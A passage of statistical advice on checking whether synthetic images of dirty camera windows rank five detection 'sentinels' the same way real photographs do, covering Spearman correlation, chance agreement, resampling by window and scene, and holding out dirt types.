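The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. Four of the five sentinels keep their relative order, but the one ranked first on synthetic images drops to fourth on real ones. Its AUROC is 0.14 lower than B's, and the team should report that loss next to ρ. With only five sentinels, a random order would give a ρ of 0.4 or more about 26% of the time, and 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. Ten or more candidates would make the result much more reliable, as long as they are not minor variants of one method.

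The number of windows also limits the precision. Photographing 40 scenes through five windows for each of six dirt types gives 1,200 soiled photographs, but only 30 independent dirt samples. The team should resample whole windows and whole scenes when it computes the uncertainty.

Finally, the team should hold out whole dirt types. If engineers adjust the generator until its mud gives the same results as real mud, agreement on mud proves little. They can instead adjust it on five types, predict how the sentinels will rank on the sixth, and repeat this for each type. If the predictions hold for dust and mud but fail for water, synthetic images can still help the team choose a sentinel for dust and mud, but the team needs real photographs to choose one for water. It also needs real photographs to estimate how often the chosen sentinel will raise an alarm, because sentinels can rank the same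 on two sets of images but have very different alarm rates.
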